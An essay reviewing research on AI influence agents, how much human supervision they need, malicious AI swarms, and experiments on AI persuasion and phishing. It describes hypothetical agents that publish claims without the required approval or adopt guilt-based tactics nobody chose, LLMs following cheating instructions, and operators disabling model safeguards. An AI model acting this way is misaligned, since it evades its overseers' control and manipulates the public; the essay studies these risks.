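# AI influence agents and how much human supervision they need

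## What an influence agent is, and what it means to supervise one

An influence agent is AI software given the goal of changing what people believe, feel, buy or do. It is built on a large language model (LLM), which developers train on text until it can write, converse and choose actions. The software also has a memory and a set of tools that let it find out what is happening, send messages, look at the results and try something else. A health department might use an influence agent to raise vaccination rates, a retailer to sell shoes, a political party to win votes, and a fraudster to steal someone's savings. The campaign owner is whoever sets the goal.

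Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how closely people should supervise such software, and part of the disagreement is over what "agent" means. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace this confusion back to the 1970s and find that it persists among the leading companies. OpenAI describes agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks for a user, while Anthropic describes them as systems in which the LLM directs its own steps and tool use. Lassiter and Bent grade systems on five dimensions: how far a system interacts with its environment, learns, runs without guidance, pursues goals and stays consistent over time. Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert, in *Reckoning with AI Agents*, their account of a 2025 symposium at Balliol College, Oxford, put a thermostat at the low end of a similar spectrum and a self-driving car much further up. In what follows, an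 agent is software built on an LLM that takes actions in several steps toward a goal, using memory and tools.

### From scripted bots to agents

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist, mostly as a demonstration. Social media later gave such programs an audience and a purpose. *The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2014) defines a social bot as a program that automatically produces content and interacts with people on social media, trying to emulate and possibly alter their behaviour. Early social bots did little more than post. In 2011 a team at Texas A&M University caught thousands of them by setting up accounts that published gibberish, reasoning that no human would want to follow them. Crude bots could still be useful in a campaign. During the 2010 US midterm elections, they sent thousands of tweets linking to websites with fake news.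 By 2014 some bots could also comment on posts, answer questions and seek out influential users.

A programmer still had to foresee most of what those bots would do. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and Wang, 2026) describes a newer generation, driven by LLMs, that adapts its language and behaviour as it goes. According to *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), older campaigns relied on repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts, whereas memory and planning let newer ones change in response to their audience.

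### The parts, and what each one adds

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) reproduces a Microsoft list of the features that distinguish agents from a bare LLM or rule-based software: planning, tool use, perception and memory. An influence agent also needs to communicate, an ability that the computer scientists Wooldridge and Jennings included in their 1995 definition of an agent.

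For example, a city health department might use an AI agent to get more residents over 65 vaccinated against flu before winter. The agent writes to people who have signed up for city messages, answers their questions and books appointments. Every message carries a label with the city's name and a notice that an AI wrote it.

The agent first perceives its situation by reading residents' replies, the booking figures and the clinics' opening hours. By contrast, a scripted bot posts on schedule whether or not anyone answers, and a plain chatbot receives only what its user types.

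Memory carries information from one contact to the next. In the personal agents that *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) covers, the memory is a file that outlasts the session. The agent writes the entries, which become part of the model's instructions every time it runs, so any entry can affect any later answer. A resident who mentioned in October that her sister had a bad reaction doesn't have to explain it again in November. Memory also preserves mistakes. If the agent records that a district "distrusts doctors" based on three angry replies, the note may affect hundreds of later messages, and a supervisor who reads only the messages will not find the cause.

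Planning lets the agent break "more vaccinations" into steps and revise them, while a script follows steps somebody wrote in advance and a chatbot responds to the current request. For example, the flu agent might find that people open its messages but don't book appointments, look for a reason, and discover that the nearest clinic closes at five.

A bot mostly broadcasts messages, and a chatbot waits for people to come to it. An influence agent can start a conversation, keep it going for weeks, and answer a person's specific objections. It can also communicate with other software. *When AI Agents Recruit*, an article on extremist recruitment, says that agents differ from standalone chatbots partly because they can split a large task into smaller ones and coordinate sub-agents to carry them out.

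Finally, the model acts through tools, which are functions it can call to fetch information or to change something outside itself, such as a calendar, a mailing system or an advertising account. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent entirely by its use of tools, partly because researchers can observe tool use but don't agree on what else makes something an agent.

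The parts form a cycle. The agent observes that bookings in one district have stalled. It chooses among possible responses, such as a reminder, a message about evening hours or a question to the clinic. It acts by sending the message about evening hours, and it records that bookings rose by a fifth. That record becomes part of the information it uses next time. A person can intervene at any point by checking what the agent observes, agreeing to its choice, stopping the action or correcting the record. People discussing supervision mostly talk about the choice and the action, and tend to forget the observation and the record.

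### Influence as a goal, open and covert

Any chatbot can change someone's mind. A resident who asks a general-purpose assistant whether flu vaccines work may well book an appointment afterwards, even though nobody gave the assistant the task of getting her to book one. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a paper on AI agents that influence one another, offers a usable test for strategic influence, which is whether one party deliberately steers another toward an intended outcome. It distinguishes persuasion, deception and coercion by how each affects the target's decision. In persuasion, the target takes in information, arguments or framings and comes to prefer the requested action.

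Incidental persuasion can still do damage. Ferrara and colleagues recount that after the Boston marathon bombing, false accusations spread widely on Twitter, mostly because bots reposted them without checking. Those bots weren't trying to convince anybody, whereas an influence agent has a goal that somebody chose and that can be inspected. Some products fall in between. A shopping assistant that helps a customer find a toaster, but whose maker also rewards it for selling the house brand, is an influence agent to the extent that the reward steers its advice.

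Because an influence agent pursues a goal, supervisors also need to judge its campaign as a whole rather than each message alone. *IO Factory* (2026), which presents a system for simulating influence campaigns, notes that the same message can matter differently depending on its source, the path it takes, how often people see it and how much they trust it. One reminder about a flu vaccination is harmless, but forty sent to an anxious widower are not, even if each would pass review.

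Influence is open when its audience can tell that they are dealing with an AI and whom it speaks for. It is covert when the campaign owner hides either fact, often behind a persona, an invented identity with its own name, history and style. An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway a public while hiding who is behind it or that it is coordinated. Schroeder and colleagues, who study covert influence, acknowledge that tools with clear disclosure and no impersonation might broaden civic engagement, for instance by helping people who lack time or fluency in the language.

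A campaign can be openly labelled as a city's own and still get its medicine wrong, or use a network of false personas to post only accurate statistics. For this reason, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) don't only check whether each item is true. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a paper about Africa, they borrow a European Union concept for foreign operations that focuses on intentional, coordinated manipulation. They also distinguish AI-assisted writing, centrally managed networks of personas, and campaigns in which many agents adapt together. They found no clear evidence, as of October 2026, of fully autonomous swarms (many AI-controlled personas that pursue one goal together and adapt to responses) running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed teams to come first, with people providing local knowledge, credibility and judgement, and software providing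 volume and translation.

### Approval, monitoring and goal-setting only

Supervision takes three basic forms. With approval, a person must agree before the agent acts. With monitoring, the agent acts on its own while a person watches and can stop it. With goal-setting only, a person sets the aim and the agent does the rest without review.

The more common names for these are human "in", "on" and "out of" the loop. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) finds an early use in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. All three categories appear in *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report on robotic weapons. The report counted a weapon as fully autonomous even with a person on the loop if supervision was so limited that the person was effectively out of the loop, a proviso that carries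 over well to influence agents.

DiNapoli, a lawyer in the US Army, wants the Department of Defense to drop the "loop" vocabulary altogether, partly because a person's place depends on which process the loop covers. For example, adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and distance from the next one. The same driver, doing the same things, is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if it is only managing speed and distance. The flu campaign has the same ambiguity. A manager who signs off a plan every Monday and never sees a message has approved the plan, but has only set a goal for the messages. The city could still truthfully say that it keeps a human in the loop.

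Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026, *Humanwashing*) think that "in the loop" now tends to be used to reassure people without committing anybody to anything. They distinguish a loop that brings a person information from one that lets the person change what happens. People who say that a friend "kept them in the loop" mean only that the friend told them what was happening. "On the loop" usually means that somebody could intervene but doesn't have to, and that person may not be watching.

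The remedy is to apply the word to a particular action. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, uses "in the loop" only when the machine acts on explicit approval of each action. It counts people who learn of an action afterwards, or never, as out of the loop. By that standard, a manager who gets a nightly summary of messages already sent is out of the loop, though the summary may still help them decide what to change the next day.

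People also move between the forms of supervision as they get used to an agent. Anthropic studied users of Claude Code, its programming agent, between late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose above 40% by the 750th session. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which seems plausible. But a programmer usually finds out quickly whether code runs, while a campaign manager may wait weeks to learn whether a message helped and may never learn that it frightened someone.

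### Five levels, and one campaign at each of them

Finer scales than these have a long history. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea machines remotely. It adopts the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The user is whoever makes the initial request, such as the department's campaign manager in the flu campaign. The user can also be another AI, so a high degree of "user involvement" need not involve a human.

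Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to run without the user's involvement. They argue that this is a design decision separate from the agent's capabilities, using examples in which the model, tools, environment and request stay fixed and only the user's role changes. We can do the same with the flu campaign, keeping the agent and goal fixed and changing only the user's role. In the second week, a rumour spreads that the vaccine has given people the flu.

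At level 1, the manager is the operator and decides whom to write to, what to say and when. The agent drafts messages when she asks and may suggest one about evening hours, but nothing goes out until she accepts it. When the rumour starts, she reads about it, decides that it needs an answer and has the agent summarise the medical evidence.

As a collaborator (level 2), she shares the planning. The agent proposes a plan and she rewrites parts of it. She writes the letters to people with serious illnesses herself and leaves the routine reminders to the agent, which decides their wording and timing. Either can pass work to the other, and she can take over any task at any time. When the agent notices the rumour in the replies, it tells her, and she writes the response while the agent keeps sending reminders.

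At level 3 the agent takes the lead and she is its consultant. It decides which district comes first, writes and sends the messages, and asks her about what she knows and prefers, such as which clinic older residents trust, or whether the city should answer the rumour in public or only when somebody asks. She decides those matters and can pause the work or ask for changes, but she may not be able to edit a message herself.

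An approver (level 4) is involved in fewer decisions. Before the launch she lists the actions that need her consent, perhaps new medical claims and any spending above 500 dollars, and the agent decides everything else. Here the agent has already decided to answer the rumour publicly and has written the answer. Because the answer contains a new medical claim, the agent asks her to approve or reject it. If she refuses, it offers alternatives. This arrangement depends on the agent recognising which actions are on the list. If it classifies the answer as a rewording of last week's leaflet, it will publish the answer without showing her. Feng and colleagues also ask how to keep an approver from rubber-stamping requests.

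The observer (level 5) sets the goal and can read the activity log, but she can intervene only by shutting down the whole campaign. The agent chooses the audience, the arguments and the spending, and decides how to reply to the rumour and whether to change course. Suppose it finds that messages about infecting one's grandchildren bring in more bookings than messages about one's own health, and switches the entire campaign to messages about grandchildren. The messages are true and carry their label, but no one at the city decided to make its older residents feel guilty.

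The levels don't match the three forms of supervision one-to-one. At level 4, a person approves the actions on the list, while the rest are either monitored or left unchecked. Level 5 counts as monitoring if somebody reads the log and as goal-setting if nobody does, even though the software is the same.

Autonomy is separable from capability in an agent's design. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can only do arithmetic but runs in the background all day with no one watching, so it has little capability and a lot of autonomy. The social bots of 2010 are a more relevant example, since they posted unsupervised and could barely do anything else. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* goes as far as scoring autonomy from the code that runs an agent, without running the agent, though Feng and colleagues object that code alone does not capture how agent and user interact. The definition of a malicious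 swarm has also moved towards separating autonomy from capability. Minimal human oversight was one of the five parts of the 2025 version, but the 2026 paper on Africa leaves it out of its list of defining properties.

Usage data are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The longest stretches of unbroken work in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. If better models alone had caused this growth, it should have jumped with each release, but it was smooth. Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than users gave them. However, the user base was also growing fast, and nearly all of the work was programming.

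Owners of autonomous agents are under pressure to supervise them less. Speakers at the symposium that Simon and colleagues summarise pointed out that much of an agent's usefulness comes from its autonomy, and that rigidly insisting on a human in the loop often defeats the purpose of using one. One employee can read fifty messages in a morning. If an influence agent is holding four thousand conversations, approving every message requires either a large staff or a much smaller campaign. The owner can still hire the staff, but doing so gives up most of what made the agent attractive.

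### Help that the agent needs, and supervision that others need

"How much human involvement does an influence agent need?" can mean two things. One is how much it needs to be effective. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) uses a five-step scale that runs from tasks the AI handles alone, through an equal partnership that does better than either side alone, to tasks in which the AI cannot function without continuous human involvement. Feng and colleagues propose measuring the involvement an agent needs through what they call assisted evaluation. Testers set a standard of success and first run the agent with no help. If it falls short, they allow approvals, then consultation, then closer collaboration, until the agent meets the standard. The level at which it first does so is the least involvement it needs. The city could try this in comparable districts and count vaccinations. More involvement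 might not lead to more vaccinations, since Feng and colleagues accept that on some tasks a user's interventions make the result worse.

The other meaning is how much supervision people other than the campaign owner need the agent to have. Feng and colleagues also propose an autonomy certificate, in which an independent body states the highest level at which a given agent may run in a given setting. New tools or a new setting would require a renewal. The two meanings can lead to very different answers. The flu agent might fill every clinic at level 5, but the city's doctors might still insist that a person approve each medical claim, because one wrong answer could harm a patient on blood thinners.

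With a programming agent, the same person often writes the request, checks the result and suffers if it fails. An influence agent acts on somebody else. The flu campaign's manager roughly shares the interests of the residents she writes to, so her supervision protects them. A fraudster who reads and approves every message before it goes out also supervises his agent closely, but this makes the fraud work better. His victims depend on outside limits set by the model's developer, a platform, a regulator or a court.

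## Why less supervision might mean more harm, and why it might not

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (final version published in *Science*, January 2026), Schroeder and colleagues argue that influence operations become more dangerous once they can run without many people. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep stable identities and remember past contacts, work toward a common aim without all sounding alike, adjust as people and platforms respond, can operate on several platforms, and need very little human oversight.

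Including minimal oversight in the definition of a swarm makes the argument hard to test. A thousand adaptive personas closely supervised by a propagandist wouldn't count as a swarm, however much damage they did, so nobody could compare closely supervised swarms with unsupervised ones. In their later paper on Africa, Schroeder and colleagues avoid this problem by treating autonomy as a matter of degree. They place swarms that revise their own intermediate objectives at the top of their scale, and call such swarms speculative.

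### From false consensus to democratic harm

The *Science* paper names five technical advances behind the worry. One person could direct thousands of personas that adapt locally and periodically synchronise with a central program. Agents can map social networks and tailor their appeals to particular communities. They pass for human well enough to weaken detectors that look for accounts behaving too much alike. They may be able to test millions of small variations on a message and spread the most effective ones faster than any human team. They can also stay in a community around the clock and gradually shift what its members treat as normal.

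The main route from there to harm is false consensus. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, but a crowd's combined judgement can beat an expert's only if its members judge independently. Suppose a resident in the flu campaign reads posts from forty neighbours who each report a bad reaction to the vaccine. If one agent wrote all forty posts, they give her no evidence, but she will probably feel that she has a lot. Schroeder and colleagues think that swarms could use the same effect to spread doubt about electoral commissions and courts, until voters accept "emergency" measures such as a postponed election. They think swarms could also drive journalists and politicians out of public life through coordinated abuse. They present both claims as conditional on how platforms rank posts and what platforms earn from engagement.

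Put as premises and conclusions, the argument runs:

1. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it.
2. Agents posing as many independent people can make a fringe opinion look popular.
3. Campaigns have so far needed human workers, who limit how much a campaign can do, how fast it adapts and how long it lasts.
4. Agents that need little supervision remove that limit.
5. So less supervision will produce more false consensus.
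6. Democracy depends on citizens who judge for themselves and who trust the institutions that count votes and settle disputes.
7. So less supervision will do more harm to democracy.

The argument depends most on the claim that labour is what limits campaigns. If the limit is something else, such as the audience's attention, removing the workers may change little.

### What the workers were doing

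Labour cost is the easiest part to put numbers on. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, used reported wages and quotas at Russian troll farms to estimate that a hand-written post costs about 44 cents. A post that a model writes and nobody reviews costs about one cent. If the model drafts and a person approves, each usable post costs

(w/(αL) + c) / p

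where w is the hourly wage, L is how many posts a person can write in an hour, α is how many times faster that person can review drafts than write them, c is the cost of running the model for one draft, and p is the share of drafts that are usable. Because c is tiny, approving drafts is cheaper than writing by hand whenever α is greater than about 1/p. If one draft in four is usable, reviewing has to be at least four times as fast as writing.

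Musser calculates that when three in four drafts are usable, switching from writing posts by hand to approving AI drafts saves more than $3 million on a campaign of ten million posts. The campaign still costs around $1.4 million by the same figures, nearly all of it for reviewers, since running the model costs a little over $100,000. Dropping approval would therefore save more than $1 million. That would matter a lot to a small party or a fraud ring and very little to a government, so cheaper labour seems more likely to bring in new campaign owners than to transform existing ones.

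These 2023 prices cover only the writing. Musser notes that maintaining a network of fake accounts often costs more than that. Agents may now be doing some of this work too. In *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, a *New York Times* story from September, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) cite US officials and security researchers who said that hundreds of agents had opened the fake accounts and filled them with posts.

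Reviewers also slow a campaign down. Cyber Front Z, a Russian operation, expected its employees to write 200 comments a shift. Someone who reviewed drafts ten times as fast would get through 2,000, and an agent that needed that person's approval couldn't change course until it came. Agents don't need shifts, so a campaign can continue for as long as somebody pays for the computing. But adapting quickly helps only if the agent is learning what changes people's beliefs. Likes and clicks come back within minutes, while a change of belief may never show up in the data, so an agent left to optimise by itself could become very good at collecting likes without getting better at changing minds.

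A human worker can also refuse. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people write instructions for a human or LLM agent that would report die rolls or taxable income on their behalf, with more money for dishonest reports. The human agents carried out only about 25 to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money, while the LLMs carried out about 60 to 95%. The LLMs' compliance fell sharply when the user's message ended by explicitly forbidding the specific lie, but milder reminders had much less effect on most models.

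The gap is probably smaller in real influence operations. The human agents in these experiments were ordinary Americans recruited online, whereas people who take a job at a troll farm have mostly accepted the work. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old by now. Still, a campaign owner can't reconfigure a reluctant employee the way they can a model. In most of the campaigns Frenkel and colleagues describe, the operators had turned off the safeguards that normally make a model refuse.

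Workers also leak information, and an operation with three employees gives them fewer chances to do so than one with three hundred. A reporter for the St Petersburg outlet *Fontanka* passed a job interview at Cyber Front Z and published what it paid, which gave Musser one of his wage figures. Leaked internal documents also exposed the Chinese company GoLaxy's apparent AI-driven operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025).

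On the other hand, Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) opens with Iranian state propagandists who used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns. Outsiders know about this because Anthropic, Claude's developer, published a report on it. Campaign owners can avoid this kind of exposure by using an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, alter and run on their own computers.

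Finally, removing people makes it harder to say who is responsible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two conditions for human control that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed in 2018 for autonomous weapons. "Tracking" requires the system's behaviour to respond to a person's reasons. "Tracing" requires a path from the behaviour back to someone who understood and could have influenced it. When people only set the goal, tracing is at risk. The flu agent discovered that guilt about grandchildren fills clinics, but nobody at the city had chosen that approach.

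An experiment by Köbis and colleagues suggests that letting owners set only an agent's goals may lead to more dishonesty, even if the agent itself is no worse than a human employee, because the owners never have to spell out the lie. About 95% of participants were honest when they reported die rolls themselves. Honesty fell to about 75% when they had to give a machine explicit rules for what to report, and to about 15% when they only had to set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Participants could earn at most 60 cents, so these percentages are not estimates for political campaigns.

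### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue more broadly that the risks to people increase as users cede more control to an agent. One reason is that errors compound over a long task, because each step builds on the last and no one is there to notice a mistake in between. Another is that people are more likely to believe a system's mistakes if it is usually right. They also warn that an agent could tailor false information to people's current fears and post it on several platforms.

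Mitchell and her colleagues cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and only people cross-checking different warning systems discovered the error. The researchers find no clear benefit in full autonomy that justifies such risks and prefer semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control. They acknowledge that others see value in full autonomy, for instance to offset human error and irrationality.

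Their evidence is weaker than the title suggests. They collected statements about agents from product pages, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, sorted them by the values at stake, and reasoned about how each risk would change with autonomy. This gives a plausible account of what could go wrong, but they didn't count how often any of it had happened.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" defines a fully autonomous agent as a system that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. An influence agent with a fixed set of tools for reading replies and sending messages falls below that level, even if it runs for a year with nobody watching. A developer could therefore follow the paper's recommendation and still sell unsupervised influence agents.

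### Whose supervision

People who argue for keeping humans in control tend to assume that the supervisors want to prevent the harm in question, as the people who cross-checked the warning in 1980 wanted to prevent a nuclear war. With influence agents, whether the supervisor wants to prevent harm depends on who the campaign owner is.

A well-meaning owner who supervises an agent catches its errors. If the owner stops supervising, errors get through, and the more people the agent writes to, the more errors there are.

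When a malicious owner corrects an agent's errors, the campaign becomes more harmful, as with the fraudster who approves every message. Schroeder and colleagues describe a political example in their Africa paper. Models work less well in many African languages than in English, and their cultural and factual mistakes can make false personas easier to spot. A local collaborator can correct these mistakes, choose the grievance that will hurt most, and supply an established account that people already trust. The agent would then meet both of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions for human control, since it responds to its owner's reasons and everything it does traces back to someone who understood it, but that control would leave its victims worse off.

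Less supervision lets a malicious campaign contact more people but makes each contact less precise. Suppose that requiring approval lets a propagandist contact only a tenth as many people but makes each contact five times as harmful. Dropping approval then doubles the total harm. If approval made each contact twenty times as harmful, dropping it would halve the harm. Nobody has measured these ratios for a real campaign. The agent-run campaigns that Frenkel and colleagues reported were crude, which fits the idea that precision suffers, though investigators are also most likely to find crude campaigns.

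Some owners are neither clearly well-meaning nor clearly malicious. A party may sincerely believe its own false claim about a rival, and a retailer may not care whether its customers can afford what they buy. In both cases, supervision will catch only what the owner regards as a mistake. Even a malicious owner sometimes wants to restrain an agent, for example if it starts inciting violence that would attract the police.

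### Attention as the scarce resource

All of this assumes that somebody is paying attention, which the best-studied influence operation gives reason to doubt. Before the 2016 US election, the Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users before and after the campaign and collected the posts that could have appeared in their feeds.

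One per cent of these users accounted for 70% of exposures to the Russian accounts, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the month before the election, the average respondent's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, against 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. People who called themselves strong Republicans got roughly nine times as many as Democrats or independents, so the material mostly went to voters who already favoured Donald Trump. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on issues, polarisation or votes. For 17 of the 18 attitude outcomes, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, conventionally a small effect.

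The study has limits. It covered only Twitter, did not assign exposure at random, and counted posts that could have appeared in a user's feed, whether or not the user read them. Eady and colleagues also suggest that the operation may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. That is a reason for caution when publicising the threat of swarms, and Schroeder and colleagues themselves note that some campaign owners may welcome being exposed because it spreads distrust.

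The *Science* paper cites the 2016 result and offers two replies. First, the Internet Research Agency also wanted to sow uncertainty and distrust, so a lack of effect on opinions and turnout doesn't show that it failed entirely. Second, the cost, pace and slow iteration of human work limited the operation, and AI can help overcome those limits.

The second reply only partly works. Cheaper labour would have produced more posts, but they might just as well have appeared in the feeds of the same 1%, still outnumbered by ordinary news. Personas that joined communities of undecided voters and held their interest could have changed the result. The case for swarms therefore depends much more on whether agents can infiltrate communities than on how much they can write. Local knowledge and trusted accounts also matter most for infiltration, and for now people supply both.

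Attention is less of an obstacle if the aim is to change the subject. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University argue this in an interview that Jackson and Hendrix (2026) published as *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. They and their colleagues followed 11 false stories that a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516 had planted about luxury purchases by the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife. Almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before one of these stories appeared, so the researchers could track it by counting posts that contained both words. On average, a story made up about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy on X in the week after it came out.

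A keyword count includes posts mocking or correcting the story, and it doesn't measure how many people read any of the posts. Linvill argues that this may not matter, because politicians who see the conversation may take it for public opinion. Schroeder and colleagues similarly expect that in African countries where most people are offline, false consensus would first reach the journalists, officials and commentators who set the national agenda. A campaign of this kind doesn't need a mass audience. But Storm-1516 got its attention through influencers who already had followers, so its success is weak evidence of what unsupervised agents could do.

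Chatbots may offer another way to get people's attention, because people who ask a question are already attentive. In October 2026, AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated false claims from a Russia-linked fake video about James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Attention matters so much partly because LLMs can persuade people who give them their attention. In the two survey experiments in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), with 19,145 participants, LLMs outperformed real campaign advertisements. But those participants had agreed to take part, whereas a covert persona has to compete for attention with everything else on the screen.

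### What would settle it

Comparing campaigns with similar owners and goals but different amounts of supervision would help show whether less supervision leads to more harm. The case for more harm would be stronger if the less supervised campaigns reached people who weren't already convinced, and if those people then changed their beliefs, their votes or what they talked about. It would also be stronger if small groups that could never have paid for a troll farm began running campaigns with measurable effects. Finding a large network of AI personas would do little to settle the question, since both sides expect such networks to exist.

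The sceptics' case would be stronger if output kept growing while reach stayed flat, if audiences remained as concentrated as they were in 2016, or if investigators kept finding that successful campaigns had experienced people choosing the targets and correcting the drafts. That last finding would still be worrying, because it would mean that the malicious campaigns with the most human involvement were the most dangerous.

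Evidence is easier to get for openly run campaigns. The city could have a person approve every message in some districts and let the agent run alone in others, then count the wrong answers, complaints and vaccinations in each. Nobody can ethically run that experiment with covert propaganda on a real electorate. Simulations such as *IO Factory* can vary the campaign freely, but they measure changes in beliefs that their designers configured. The nearest substitute is probably to use Eady and colleagues' method, which links surveys to people's feeds, during a campaign that agents are known to have run. The observatory for influence campaigns that Schroeder and colleagues propose could help identify such a campaign.

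Even then, investigators could study only the campaigns they had caught. A swarm good enough to pass for a real public might never be caught, so finding only crude failures doesn't prove that skilled campaigns don't exist. But an undetected campaign that changed many minds should still leave signs, such as a shift in polls or searches that ordinary news can't explain. The longer researchers look for such signs without finding them, the weaker the case for large hidden effects.

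## Experiments on people: AI persuasion with and without human help

Agents can replace a troll farm's workers only if their messages persuade people without anyone improving them first. Since 2021, some researchers have compared what a model writes alone with what it writes with human help, and others have compared models with human persuaders on the same task. The human contribution to the wording has shrunk quickly in these experiments, but most of the experiments leave out the other work that people do in a campaign.

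### Editing the model's drafts

In the earliest of these comparisons, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021. They took six articles from covert campaigns that probably served Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, write three new articles on each topic. Participants then said whether they agreed with an article's main claim, for instance that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. Among people who had read nothing on the topic, 24.4% agreed, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's unedited articles.

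A little human help closed most of the gap. Agreement rose to 45.6% when a person discarded the two of 18 articles that didn't make the intended point, and to 46.4% when a fluent English speaker edited the material given to GPT-3. Neither figure differs significantly from the result for the original propaganda. Goldstein and colleagues also report 52.7% for edited material combined with the best of the three articles on each topic, but they chose the best articles using the participants' answers. Some of those articles probably scored highest by luck, and a propagandist would have had to test them all to identify the best. The survey measured agreement immediately after reading, with no follow-up, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

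The value of human help fell fast in phishing, which uses emails to trick people into clicking on a link. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), 30 to 44% of recipients clicked on a link in emails written by GPT-4. The rate was 69 to 79% for emails based on an expert method and 43 to 81% for a combination of the two. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent each of 101 people one of four kinds of email. Fully automated emails got clicks from 54% of recipients, the same as emails by human experts. When a person could correct the AI's email before it went out, the rate was 56%. Ordinary spam got 12%.

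The people who checked the AI's emails changed the text of 48% of them, usually by a word or two, and corrected the background research for 8%. Even an email that needed no changes took about a minute to check. Heiding and colleagues conclude that human help with phishing is already becoming redundant, given its cost.

A sample of 101 people is small for that conclusion. Each group had about 25 members, so one click changed a group's click rate by four percentage points, and the result is compatible with human help raising or lowering the rate by as much as 25 points. The comparison with experts was also uneven, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group while the AI tailored an email to each recipient. A click is a momentary action, so the study provides no evidence about lasting influence.

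A Russian-backed propaganda site provided a more realistic test when it chose to adopt AI. *Generative propaganda* describes a survey experiment that used the site's articles on the war in Ukraine from before and after the change. Dolan (2025) reports that the site published much more with AI and that its articles remained as persuasive and credible as before. But the propaganda was AI-assisted, and the experiment didn't test what would have happened without the site's staff.

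### Against expert persuaders

Experiments can also test whether people can still add anything to AI persuasion by giving skilled persuaders every advantage and seeing whether they can beat the AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026 with 6,923 participants.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Their partner was either a person or one of several leading models, and nobody told them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how much more each group of human persuaders shifted ratings than the control chat did, and how much more the AI shifted them than the humans did.

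| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, with the AI as coach | 9.7 | 4.1 |

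The debaters included four world champions, chose the issues themselves, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The tool gained them about one point, which could be chance. None of the 275 individual persuaders did better than the AI's average. Among participants who began by opposing the policy, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

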